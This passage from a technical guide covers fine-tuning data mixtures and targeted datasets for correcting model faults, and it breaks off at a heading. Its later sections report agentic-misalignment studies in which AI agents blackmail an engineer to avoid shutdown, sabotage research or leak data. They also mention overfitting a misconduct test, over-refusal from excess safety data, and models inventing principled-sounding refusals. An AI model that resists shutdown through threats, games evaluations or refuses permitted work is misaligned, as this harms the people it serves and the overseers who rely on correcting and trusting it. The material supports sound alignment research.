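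Repetition may not be the only cause, because the 10% sets also had an unusual balance of short and long preferred replies. People preferred the shorter reply in 40% of comparisons in the full pool, but in 81% of those in one 10% set. The set with a loss of 1.02 was much closer to the full pool, at 45%, so length alone probably doesn't explain the harm. A loss above 0.693 means that the model was often confidently wrong, as would happen if it had memorised a small set.

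The effective number of examples is a quick check for this kind of concentration:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 100,000 conversations in the worked example have an effective number of about 97,000 with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and about 67,000 with a human weight of 3. If training uses token averaging, each weight in this formula should first be multiplied by the length of the reply. The effective number measures how unequal the weights are, but not whether the conversations with the most weight are similar.

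Weights can reduce variety even when none of them is large, because quality scores differ between types of task. If a developer gave excellent prompts a weight of 1 and all others 0.5, the Tulu 3 ratings given earlier would produce an average weight of 0.98 for mathematics, where 96% of prompts were excellent, and 0.62 for brainstorming, where 24% were. The ratio of brainstorming to mathematics would fall by more than a third, although the developer intended only to favour good examples. Dividing each weight by the average for its task type prevents this. The scores then determine which brainstorming conversations count most, and the developer can set the total amount of brainstorming separately.

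## Setting the share of each source

Developers mostly set the shares of chat, mathematics, code, tool use and safety data by experiment. They train a model on a trial mixture, change the share of one category, train again, and compare scores on every skill they care about. The results are easy to misread because these experiments often change the total amount of data along with the shares, and because the effect of one category depends on what else is in the mixture.

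### Adding and removing categories

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes the open version of this procedure, which the Allen Institute for AI used to build the mixture of that name. The team started with Llama 3.1 trained on the older Tulu 2 mixture and listed the skills on which it trailed the best models. For each skill, they trained specialised models and kept the data that gave the highest score, ignoring every other benchmark. These scores gave a rough upper limit for a general model. The team then combined the specialised sets, retrained, and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets to improve the skills that still lagged. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, which lowered the scores slightly but made them more reliable.

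Once the mixture was final, the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without one group of data at a time.

| Data removed | Average of 12 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Persona | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
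| Mathematics | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Persona data consists of mathematics, coding and precise-instruction prompts that a model wrote from the viewpoint of invented people. Training without it lowered the IFEval score by 19 points, probably because of the missing precise-instruction examples, which make up only 3% of the full mixture. A category with a small share can therefore have a large effect on a benchmark score.

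These changes in the average are larger than chance would explain. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. But three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a single comparison at that size could easily miss a two-point effect.

Removal tests can also make useful data look worthless if another source teaches the same skill. Persona prompts supply two thirds of Tulu 3's mathematics examples, yet the GSM8K score rose slightly without them. It fell by 12 points only when the team removed all the mathematics data. That run also trained on a third fewer examples, which may explain some of its lost points. Replacing the removed data with more examples from the other categories would separate the two effects.

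*Olmo 3* instead tests each category by adding as many as 100,000 of its examples to a base mix of 100,000, which is small enough that each run needs little compute. The average below covers eight benchmarks.

| Data added | Average | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 6.6 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 14.2 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
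| Code | 28.7 | 6.9 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 7.9 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 6.5 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | 6.9 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |

Adding precise-instruction examples raised the GSM8K score more than adding mathematics examples did, perhaps because the model learned to give its answer in the expected form. All the other additions lowered the IFEval score, which suggests that the new data diluted the instruction-following examples in the base mix.

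The safety result seems to contradict *Tulu 3*, which concluded that safety data was largely independent of other skills. But safety examples make up only 12% of the Tulu 3 data, while they could be as much as half of the data in the *Olmo 3* test. That test also had no safety benchmark, so its average included the losses on other skills but not any improvement in safety.

*Olmo 3* reports that each dataset generally helped on at least one evaluation, so the team included at least part of every dataset. This is a weak standard, because a useless dataset with an even chance of raising each of eight independent scores will raise at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Before testing a dataset, a developer should decide which score it is meant to improve and by how much.

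The final step is to retrain on the full mixture, because effects measured one at a time don't simply add up. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model for tool use raised its score on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, from 25.3 to 46.4, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 20.0 to 10.1. Retraining on the combined data kept nearly all of the tool-use gain (45.3) and most of the chat score (17.0).

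### The shares developers arrived at

The published counts for the two Allen Institute mixtures give these shares by number of examples:

| Category | Tulu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 12.4% | 14.4% |
| Precise instructions | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| Code | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | – | 21.9% |
| Tool use | – | 10.6% |
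| Safety | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge, science and tables | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Multilingual | 10.6% | 4.6% |

The safety share fell by more than half from Tulu 3 to Olmo 3 because the rest of the mixture grew. The number of safety examples barely changed, from about 111,000 to 110,000. Shares alone can therefore mislead readers about what a developer changed, so a report should also state the counts.

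Later projects often adjust an existing mixture instead of building a new one. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 data for reasoning models but triples the tool-use part, which held 2.47% of the tokens. This makes the whole mixture 4.9% larger and raises the tool-use share to 7.1%.

ZTE set the shares for *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) by a more mechanical rule. It trained the same base model separately on mathematics, code and everything else, measured each version's average gain over Qwen's own assistant, and divided 150,000 examples according to those gains. The mixture contained 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 code examples and 89,000 others. Fixing the total let ZTE compare mixtures without also changing the amount of data. The resulting model averaged 60.99 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 55.01 for Qwen's assistant.

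More than half of that improvement came from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the score rose from 25.6 to 61.5. ZTE warns that some of its general text may resemble these puzzles. Because the rule uses average gains, the shares depend on the choice of benchmarks, and ZebraLogic affects them strongly. The model trained on other text gained 4.3 points on average and the one trained on mathematics gained 1.6, but without ZebraLogic the gains would be 0.9 and 1.7, and the rule would favour mathematics.

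The new mixture also lowered the IFEval score from 82.6 to 77.1. In a separate run, adding examples made for instruction following brought it back to 82.3. But adding more code data raised the score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 88.6 to 91.0 without improving the coding score, so adding data labeled for a skill doesn't always improve that skill.

### Beam's table of shares

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* tabulates shares by both examples and tokens, but only for the SFT data of Beam's alignment teacher. This model supplied conversational behaviour, safety and instruction following during the final distillation, while a separate agentic teacher supplied reasoning, coding and tool use.

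| SFT data for the alignment teacher | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data shared with the agentic teacher | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Collaboration with users and tool use | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Multi-turn instruction following | 2.83% | 0.51% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Knowing when to decline a factual question | 0.91% | 0.03% |
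| Model identity | 0.48% | 0.01% |

Software engineering, science and terminal work make up more than half of the data for a model meant to handle conversation. Reflection found that sharing these examples with the agentic teacher made the later distillation converge faster and gave the alignment teacher a better starting point for its training. The small sets at the bottom introduce behaviours for the later RL stage to build on.

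The two columns differ because the examples vary in length. An average multi-turn conversation is 1.6 times as long as the average example, while an identity example is about a fiftieth as long. If training averages the loss over tokens, the identity data gets almost no weight. Even the token column may not match each source's share of the loss. The long-document tasks have inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the loss mask normally excludes inputs. If Reflection's token counts include inputs, as the totals in *Olmo Hybrid* do, most of the long-document row's 8.56% contributes nothing to the loss.

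The table sorts examples by purpose, so it doesn't show how much of the data people wrote, though the rest of the report gives some details. The multi-turn conversations open with real users' prompts from WildChat, but a simulated user continues them and a model writes the replies. Older Beam checkpoints wrote the examples shared with the agentic teacher and those about declining questions. For long documents, outside vendors wrote some of the tasks and an open-weight model wrote the answers. The identity examples are partly handwritten and partly synthetic, but the report doesn't give the proportions. Models clearly wrote most of the replies, but these figures aren't enough to calculate the percentage that people wrote or to tell whether other shares would have worked better.

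### How much of one source to add

A dose-response test varies the amount of one kind of data and compares the results. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran an early one in *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*. They assembled more than 40,000 Chinese examples covering ten abilities, had people check each one, and trained models on increasing amounts. They compared these with models trained on up to 41,000 synthetic examples, in which GPT-4 answered prompts from Alpaca. Adding more synthetic data soon stopped improving the average score. When they added 0, 2,560 or 41,000 synthetic examples to the human-curated data, they again found a limit to how much the synthetic data could help.

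The comparison favours the human-curated data, because most of the test questions came from the same sources. The Alpaca prompts were also poor by later standards. The result is therefore good evidence that adding more data from a weak source eventually stops helping, but it does little to show that synthetic data in general has the same limit.

Results with newer models also suggest that such limits depend on what the model has already learned. In Luo and colleagues' five-round experiment, prompts the model wrote itself helped only when they targeted its weak skills. When the *Olmo 3* team continued SFT on a reasoning model using answers from Qwen3-32B, the model's benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B was much stronger on those benchmarks. The team suspects that these answers were worse than the ones the model had already trained on.

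The useful number of examples also depends on the skill. When Song and colleagues doubled the logic examples from 2,000 to 4,000, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 26 to 37. Using five times as many fiction examples left its score for continuing novels almost the same (52, down from 53), while a model twice the size scored 62. Creative writing scores levelled off at around 1,000 examples, and ethics and role-play scores hardly changed with any amount.

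Song and colleagues used these findings to change the shares in a mixture of 10,000 examples. They cut ethics and role-play from 1,000 examples each to 64 and replaced them with examples from more responsive categories. Scores on AGIEval rose by 0.5 to 2.9 points across three models. But neither of the exam benchmarks they used measures role-play, so the test couldn't detect much of the harm the cut might have done. Quadrupling the data raised the weakest model's AGIEval score by 3 points but the strongest model's by only 0.1.

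Too much of a source can even harm the skill it is meant to protect. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixes generated safety examples into later training on other tasks. With a mixing ratio of 0.1, an OLMo 2 model trained on GSM8K gave fewer harmful responses on a jailbreak test, with the rate falling from 2.94% to 1.67%. For a Llama 3 model, the rate rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the ratio approached 0.3. The suggested cause is noise in the generated examples, in which case the best share would depend on their quality. A developer should therefore test at least three amounts of any important category, since two can't reveal a peak between them.

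### Predicting a mixture from small runs

Testing every combination is impractical. With three categories and shares in steps of an eighth, there are 21 mixtures in which each category has at least one eighth, and the number grows quickly as developers add categories. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead fit a curve to small training runs and calculate the best shares from it. The quantity they fit is the validation loss, meaning the model's loss on examples held out of training. For category $i$, they estimate it as

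$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ the number from category $i$. The term with $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ converts tokens from the other categories into an equivalent amount of category $i$, to allow for skills that transfer. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, $C_i$ sets the size of the rest, and $\beta_i$ sets how fast it shrinks. The procedure is as follows:

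1. Train on a small mixture with equal amounts of each category.
2. For each category in turn, train again with a third, a half, twice and three times its original amount.
3. Fit the five constants for each category to the measured losses.
4. Find the shares that give the lowest total predicted loss for the full training budget.

For instruction following, mathematics and code, this takes 13 runs and a total of about 29 million tokens. Trying all 21 mixtures at a budget of 200 million tokens each would take 4.2 billion tokens, 143 times as many. Across four models and three budgets, the predicted mixture's perplexity was on average only 0.66% higher than that of the best of the 21.

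Loss changes slowly with the amount of data, which makes that accuracy less impressive. In the fit for Llama-3.2-3B, $\beta$ is 0.051 for instruction following. Ignoring transfer, tripling the data would reduce the removable part of the loss by only 5.5%. Many different mixtures will therefore have similar losses. The best shares also changed with the budget, so a developer can't simply copy them from a small run. The largest budget in the test was 200 million tokens, whereas the instruction stage of *Olmo Hybrid* used 3.4 billion.

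Other methods use small models to choose the mixture for large ones. RegMix, developed for pretraining, fits a regression to the losses of many small models. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), it assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays largely the same at larger sizes. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that mixtures chosen on small models may not work well on large ones. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that results from tiny models become unreliable when developers optimise mathematics and code together, because these models have had too little training to do either. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) applies the approach to SFT with larger test models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It describes fitting a curve to the effect of each data category, then training in two stages,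 with varied data first and more mathematics and code later.

### Why the lowest loss may not give the best assistant

An assistant that gets slightly better at predicting someone else's wording may not write better replies itself. Li, Liu and Xing trained Llama-3.1-70B on the Tulu 3 data with four sets of shares, and their own results show how far validation loss and benchmark scores can diverge.

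| Shares | Average perplexity | Average of six benchmarks | Perplexity, precise instructions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.127 | 61.1 | 2.167 | 65.3 |
| Equal tokens | 2.244 | 63.6 | 2.274 | 46.7 |
| Equal examples | 2.212 | 60.2 | 2.254 | 45.8 |
| Predicted best | 2.080 | 63.8 | 2.056 | 51.2 |

The predicted mixture had the lowest average perplexity and the highest benchmark average, but the equal-token mixture came within 0.2 points of that benchmark average despite having the worst perplexity. The predicted mixture also had the best perplexity on precise instructions, yet its IFEval score fell 14 points from the original level. Li, Liu and Xing suspect overfitting, because the new shares required more precise-instruction data than Tulu 3 contains, so they had to repeat examples. When they reweighted Orca, a collection sorted by source dataset instead of by skill, validation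 loss had no relationship with benchmark scores. Predictions are more useful when the categories are skills and the validation examples resemble the tasks the assistant will face.

The SFT mixture with the best benchmark scores may not remain the best after RL. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) compares SFT mixtures for a model that handles text, sound and video. Training on multiple-choice questions alone gave an average score of 39.9 after SFT, and adding open-ended questions raised it to 44.0. After identical RL on multiple-choice questions, the model whose SFT used only multiple-choice questions averaged 49.4, while the other averaged 46.3. A developer who plans to use RL should therefore take models trained on the two or three best mixtures through at least a short RL run before choosing a mixture.

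## Writing single-turn examples to correct one behaviour

The smallest rows in Beam's table, for safety, declining questions and model identity, are targeted data, which are small sets of examples that teach or correct one behaviour. Developers usually write each example as one prompt and one reply because these are quick to produce and check. The correction must also hold in long conversations and tool use, where some of the most serious faults appear.

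Two papers from 2023 showed how little data a correction can take. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the total, to ordinary instruction data. The models became much safer with little loss on standard benchmarks, but larger amounts of safety data made them refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) addressed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They took claims with known answers from public datasets, attached an invented user's opinion to each, and trained models to give the right answer whatever the user thought. Software can easily generate such examples, but only for questions that have an answer key. More recent work deals with faults that have no answer key,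 such as misconduct by an agent under pressure.

### From a fault to a training set

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the fault as something a reader could recognise in a transcript. Write down what should replace it, and when the old behaviour would be correct.
2. Write varied prompts that would bring out the fault.
3. Draft a reply to each prompt under a temporary instruction that describes the desired behaviour. The instruction goes in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message.
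4. Rewrite each reply, or have a model rewrite it, with the written definition in view.
5. Remove the temporary instruction.
6. Filter out examples that are wrong, unrealistic or nearly identical to others.
7. Mix the remaining examples with ordinary SFT data, which protects abilities that the new set doesn't exercise.
8. Test the trained model on situations unlike those in the set.

Suppose an assistant tends to accept users' mistaken facts. One prompt might state that 350°F is 220°C and ask how long to bake a pie at that temperature. The temporary instruction tells the teacher model to check the user's facts and correct them politely, but the stored example contains only the question and the reply. A matching prompt gives the right figure, about 177°C, and the teacher accepts it. Without this second example, the assistant could learn to contradict every user. In *Automated Researchers Can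 Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised corrections for ten kinds of fault, and 55% of the 1,601 methods they proposed used matched pairs like this.

Removing the instruction from the training examples makes a prompted behaviour the default. The teacher samples a reply $y$ from $p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid c, x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is the instruction. Training then raises $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the student gives the same reply without the instruction. If $c$ stayed in the example, the student would mostly learn to obey $c$, which it could probably do already.

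### Anthropic's correction for agents that blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a targeted correction. Anthropic had tested models as agents with access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

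The misconduct rate is an average over three scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. For the first correction, Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. An LLM judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well. Training on them lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering with the reward model Anthropic used for RL worked even less well.

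In the second version, Claude wrote the replies under a temporary instruction. The most effective instruction described an agent that admits uncertainty, works openly within the rules, argues against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to people. Training on these replies, with the instruction removed, lowered the rate to about 3%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
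|---|---|---|
| None of these sets | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, replies drafted under the best instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant refuses to misbehave in both kinds of test-like data, so the difference has to come from the rest of the reply. In one transcript written without an instruction, the agent weighs its goals at length and rejects sabotage in a sentence near the end. In one written with the best instruction, the agent says a proposed change to performance records would be falsification, agrees that the metric is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut several sets to 8,000 transcripts, so the number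 of examples doesn't explain the difference.

Filtering by action was also a weak safeguard in a separate experiment on tool-use data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic transcripts of this kind. The original model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs. After training on transcripts from an adversarial setup, it leaked in about 24%, and filtering the transcripts to leave only benign actions made no real difference. Even transcripts that were benign from the start raised the rate to 15.5%, so some of the increase came simply from training on synthetic tool-use transcripts.

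The last row of Anthropic's table is the most useful for anyone designing targeted data. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools to control and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, which is about 28 times as much data.

To make the set, Claude read a summary of the fault and Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It listed relevant principles, then types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type, which produced variety with little effort. Claude then wrote the prompts and revised them under guidance about realism. Real users rarely introduce themselves by name or write several tidy paragraphs of background, and if a system prompt mentions tools the model can't see, the model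 disputes having them. Finally, Claude drafted a reply under a temporary instruction, and a fresh instance rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect 20% or 25% of network capacity without human approval, instead of 10%. An earlier automated response had cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a number, explains who should decide, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures immediately but requiring human approval for larger ones. The conversation concerns the tension between a legitimate goal and human oversight, though it never mentions blackmail or an AI facing replacement.

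Kutasov and colleagues also tested the method with individual steps left out. When they skipped revising the prompts, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. When they skipped the final rewrite of the replies, it was 19%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 both drafted and rewrote the replies, so the gain didn't depend on a stronger teacher.

They conclude that examples showing the reasons for good conduct work better than examples showing only the conduct. The comparison of test-like sets supports this, because the action was the same in both sets. The rewriting result is harder to interpret, because a rewrite can change the advice, tone and level of detail as well as the reasons. "Reasons" here means the explanation the user sees. Claude's separate reasoning mode was off in all of these datasets.

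The appendix describes one exception to removing the instruction. Some examples had a new system prompt, added after the good reply was produced, that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training on these examples lowered misconduct further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even when prompted to do otherwise.

### How training on the test's format can hide a fault

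A fall in misconduct from 22% to 1% after training on test-like data shows that the model behaves well in that kind of scenario. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from the training data. Direct training had lowered the score without removing much of the underlying fault, and had made the test less useful for detecting that fault. The advice-trained model did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on either the smaller or the larger test-like set.

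Chen and colleagues found the same problem without any test-like training data. Their agents could see a benchmark's name and the score of each trained model, but never its questions. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that training had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. When the agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to take over the assistant, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened it by 11.9% on a third. In a larger experiment, three teams each worked on one of three tests of harmful requests. Each team's score rose on its chosen test, but the average change on the tests it hadn't used was close to zero. Choosing among many training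 sets by their scores on one test is enough to overfit to that test, even if nobody copies its questions.

In their main runs, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which stays low if any benchmark fails to improve. The winning methods then beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten faults. Training directly on the fault's format can still make sense when the fault is narrow, such as when one known wording gets past a refusal.

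### Google DeepMind's trait study

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a study that used much the same method to instil a list of positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash, such as sticking to a sound judgement under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a scenario for each trait, answered it with the trait in its system prompt, and refined the answer in a separate context. A final grader removed unrealistic examples, and software removed prompts that were too similar.

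The team also generated a reply to each prompt without the trait in the system prompt, so that the model criticising the prompts had Gemini's default reply for comparison. If that reply consisted of platitudes, the critic could rewrite the prompt to force a more specific answer. A prompt that the model already handles well teaches it little about the trait.

The training examples were single-turn advice, so the team chose four tests that differed from them in at least one way:

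| Test | Form | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Multi-turn | A simulated therapy client who presses it to endorse delusions |
| Constraint violation | Single prompt, with tools | Pressure to meet a target by breaking rules |
| Agentic misalignment | Multi-turn, with tools | A threat to its autonomy or its goal |
| Trait audit | Five turns | An auditor that adapts its strategy to make the model violate a trait |

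SFT on the synthetic examples improved results on all four, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Measures of general ability mostly changed little. The team also tried a form of DPO, which was sometimes slightly better but harder to keep stable, so they recommend SFT.

This is encouraging and partly independent support for Anthropic's result. The developer was different and the tests were unlike the training data, but the team borrowed the design from Anthropic. The team's practical advice also agrees with Anthropic's experiment. A developer who can use the best model for only one step should use it to criticise and rewrite the replies.

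### Identity and declining to answer

Some targeted data, like the small sets in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, serves only as a starting point for RL. Reflection paired half of the identity examples with the default system prompt and half with a generic one that called the model a helpful assistant, so the model had to identify itself correctly without always seeing the same introduction. RL then added ordinary questions about identity and adversarial attempts to change the model's identity, and a judge scored the replies.

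Identity can also affect other behaviour. In one of Anthropic's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the new name weakened the model's link to the character that safety training had shaped. A correction may therefore need testing under other names and system prompts, especially if customers will rebrand the assistant.

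To find out which questions Beam should decline, Reflection generated short factual questions with a single answer and sampled 16 replies to each from an older checkpoint, at six settings for the amount of reasoning. It took examples of declining from questions where most replies were refusals and the rest were wrong, and correct answers from questions where most replies were correct and the rest were refusals. It left out questions that produced both right and wrong answers, because it was unclear whether Beam should decline them.

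In the final set, about two thirds of the responses declined to answer and one third answered correctly. A deployed model should decline far less often, but the starting model rarely declined, and this set was less than 1% of the SFT examples. RL then set the balance between answering and declining, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward for answering is $p$, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.5.

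After RL, the behaviour held up better when Beam reasoned for longer. Before RL, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it had declined at low effort. After RL, this fell to 12%. Accuracy on questions that Beam had known from the start stayed about the same. The correction changed whether Beam tried to answer a question, without adding any facts.

### How many examples a correction needs

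The right number of examples depends on the fault. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the median training set had about 300 examples for social bias, 450 for deception or sycophancy, 900 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) and 2,800 for unsupported claims. For most faults, the higher-scoring methods didn't use more data than the lower-scoring ones. The methods differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that extra examples are useless, but it is a good reason to improve a few hundred examples before generating thousands. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a larger standard set of 5,000 filtered examples for each of 66 values, with one pass through the data.

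Training an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of its gap to a perfect score on an audit of ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The checkpoint had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The examples came from simple templates and public datasets, and the set was the best of more than 50 that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested over about 60 hours. Sonnet 5 could change only the data. Anthropic calls the set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

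That comparison is biased towards the small set, because Sonnet 5 chose it for its score on this audit, while the production procedure also has to deal with problems the audit doesn't measure. The result still shows that a few thousand well-chosen examples can greatly reduce known faults in a strong model.

Better data can't always make up for the limits of SFT. Chen and colleagues ran a separate search on sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. With public data, the agents' best SFT method closed 6.0% of the gap. When the agents could construct any data within the rules, it closed 4.5%. When they could also train the model to match the full token probabilities of a modified copy of itself, their best method closed 18.7%, and with no restriction on the training method it closed 26.4%. The SFT score was low partly because it depended heavily on the hardest benchmark. SFT closed around 40% of the gap on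 a test of feedback to users, but almost none on a test of judging personal conflicts. The rules also banned replies from a stronger teacher, which most developers could use.

### When single-turn corrections transfer

Claude 4's chat-based safety training worked in chat but failed in agents with tools, so single-turn data doesn't transfer to agents just because it concerns safety. Anthropic's advice set was also chat without tools, yet it changed how the agent behaved. The most likely reason is that training on the advice gave the model practice at judging whether a good end justifies deception or evading oversight, which the agent later had to judge for itself. Refusing a stranger's harmful request gives it little practice at this.

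Single-turn corrections seem least likely to transfer to longer conversations when the fault depends on the order of events. For example, an assistant can't abandon a correct answer after two objections from the user if the conversation has only one turn. Wei and colleagues' templates can teach a model to disagree with an opinion in the opening message, but they don't include repeated objections. Reflection therefore wrote multi-turn SFT examples for four instruction-following skills in Beam: remembering a standing instruction, applying a conditional instruction only when its condition holds, combining a general instruction with a request for one turn, and replacing an old instruction with a new one. To correct a fault of this kind, a developer should include the earlier turns in the training example and compute the loss only on the replies worth copying.

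Google DeepMind's synthetic data contained no tool calls, and Gemini sometimes became worse at using tools when the team trained it on this data without enough ordinary SFT data. A model that can no longer send emails will score better on a test for threatening emails, even if training hasn't corrected the behaviour. It may also invent an excuse that reads like a principled refusal. The evaluation should therefore include harmless tasks that need the same tools, and the developer should interpret the misconduct score only alongside the success rate on those tasks.

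Small changes to the context around a user's message can help a correction generalise. Kutasov and colleagues took chat prompts from their RL training, added definitions of tools that the requests didn't need, and made the system prompts more varied and complex, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The model then improved faster on the misconduct scenarios, and the difference was small but significant. Making the same change to an SFT set takes almost no work, although this experiment didn't test it there.

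### Explaining the principle before showing examples

A few good replies can be consistent with several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on identical chats in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on synthetic documents that explained such preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to American culture. Both copies learned the same cheese preferences from the chats, but the documents determined how they generalised. The first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

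This extra stage is midtraining, which comes between pretraining and SFT and uses ordinary documents instead of conversations. In model spec midtraining, the documents discuss the developer's written specification of how the model should behave. Li and colleagues applied it to the same kind of scenario as Anthropic's, in which an email agent discovers it may be replaced. The chat examples were all single-turn.

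| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 68% | 54% |
| Single-turn chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the specification, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Single-turn chats alone transferred well to one model and badly to the other. Midtraining cut the number of chats needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of chat. This advantage shrank as the number of chats grew. With up to 80,000 examples, chats with written-out reasoning brought Qwen3-32B's misconduct close to zero without midtraining, although at that scale the test was too easy to distinguish between the methods.

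Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show that changing a small share of the fine-tuning examples can greatly change how a model behaves. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by lowest price. After midtraining a model on the charter, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 single-turn examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured price cut this to 13%.

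The model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Similarly, Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to test whether a correction worked. Before adding targeted data, a developer should search the rest of the training mixture for examples that teach the opposite, because a small number could undo the correction.

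Midtraining only partly filled gaps in the chat examples. Two of the charter's seven rules never affected the answer in the chats. Midtraining raised the rate at which one model followed those two rules from 19% to 53%, and raised another model's rate from 26% to 37%. The task was artificial and most conditions had only one training run, but the results suggest that chat examples should demonstrate every rule that matters.

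### Whether corrections survive reinforcement learning

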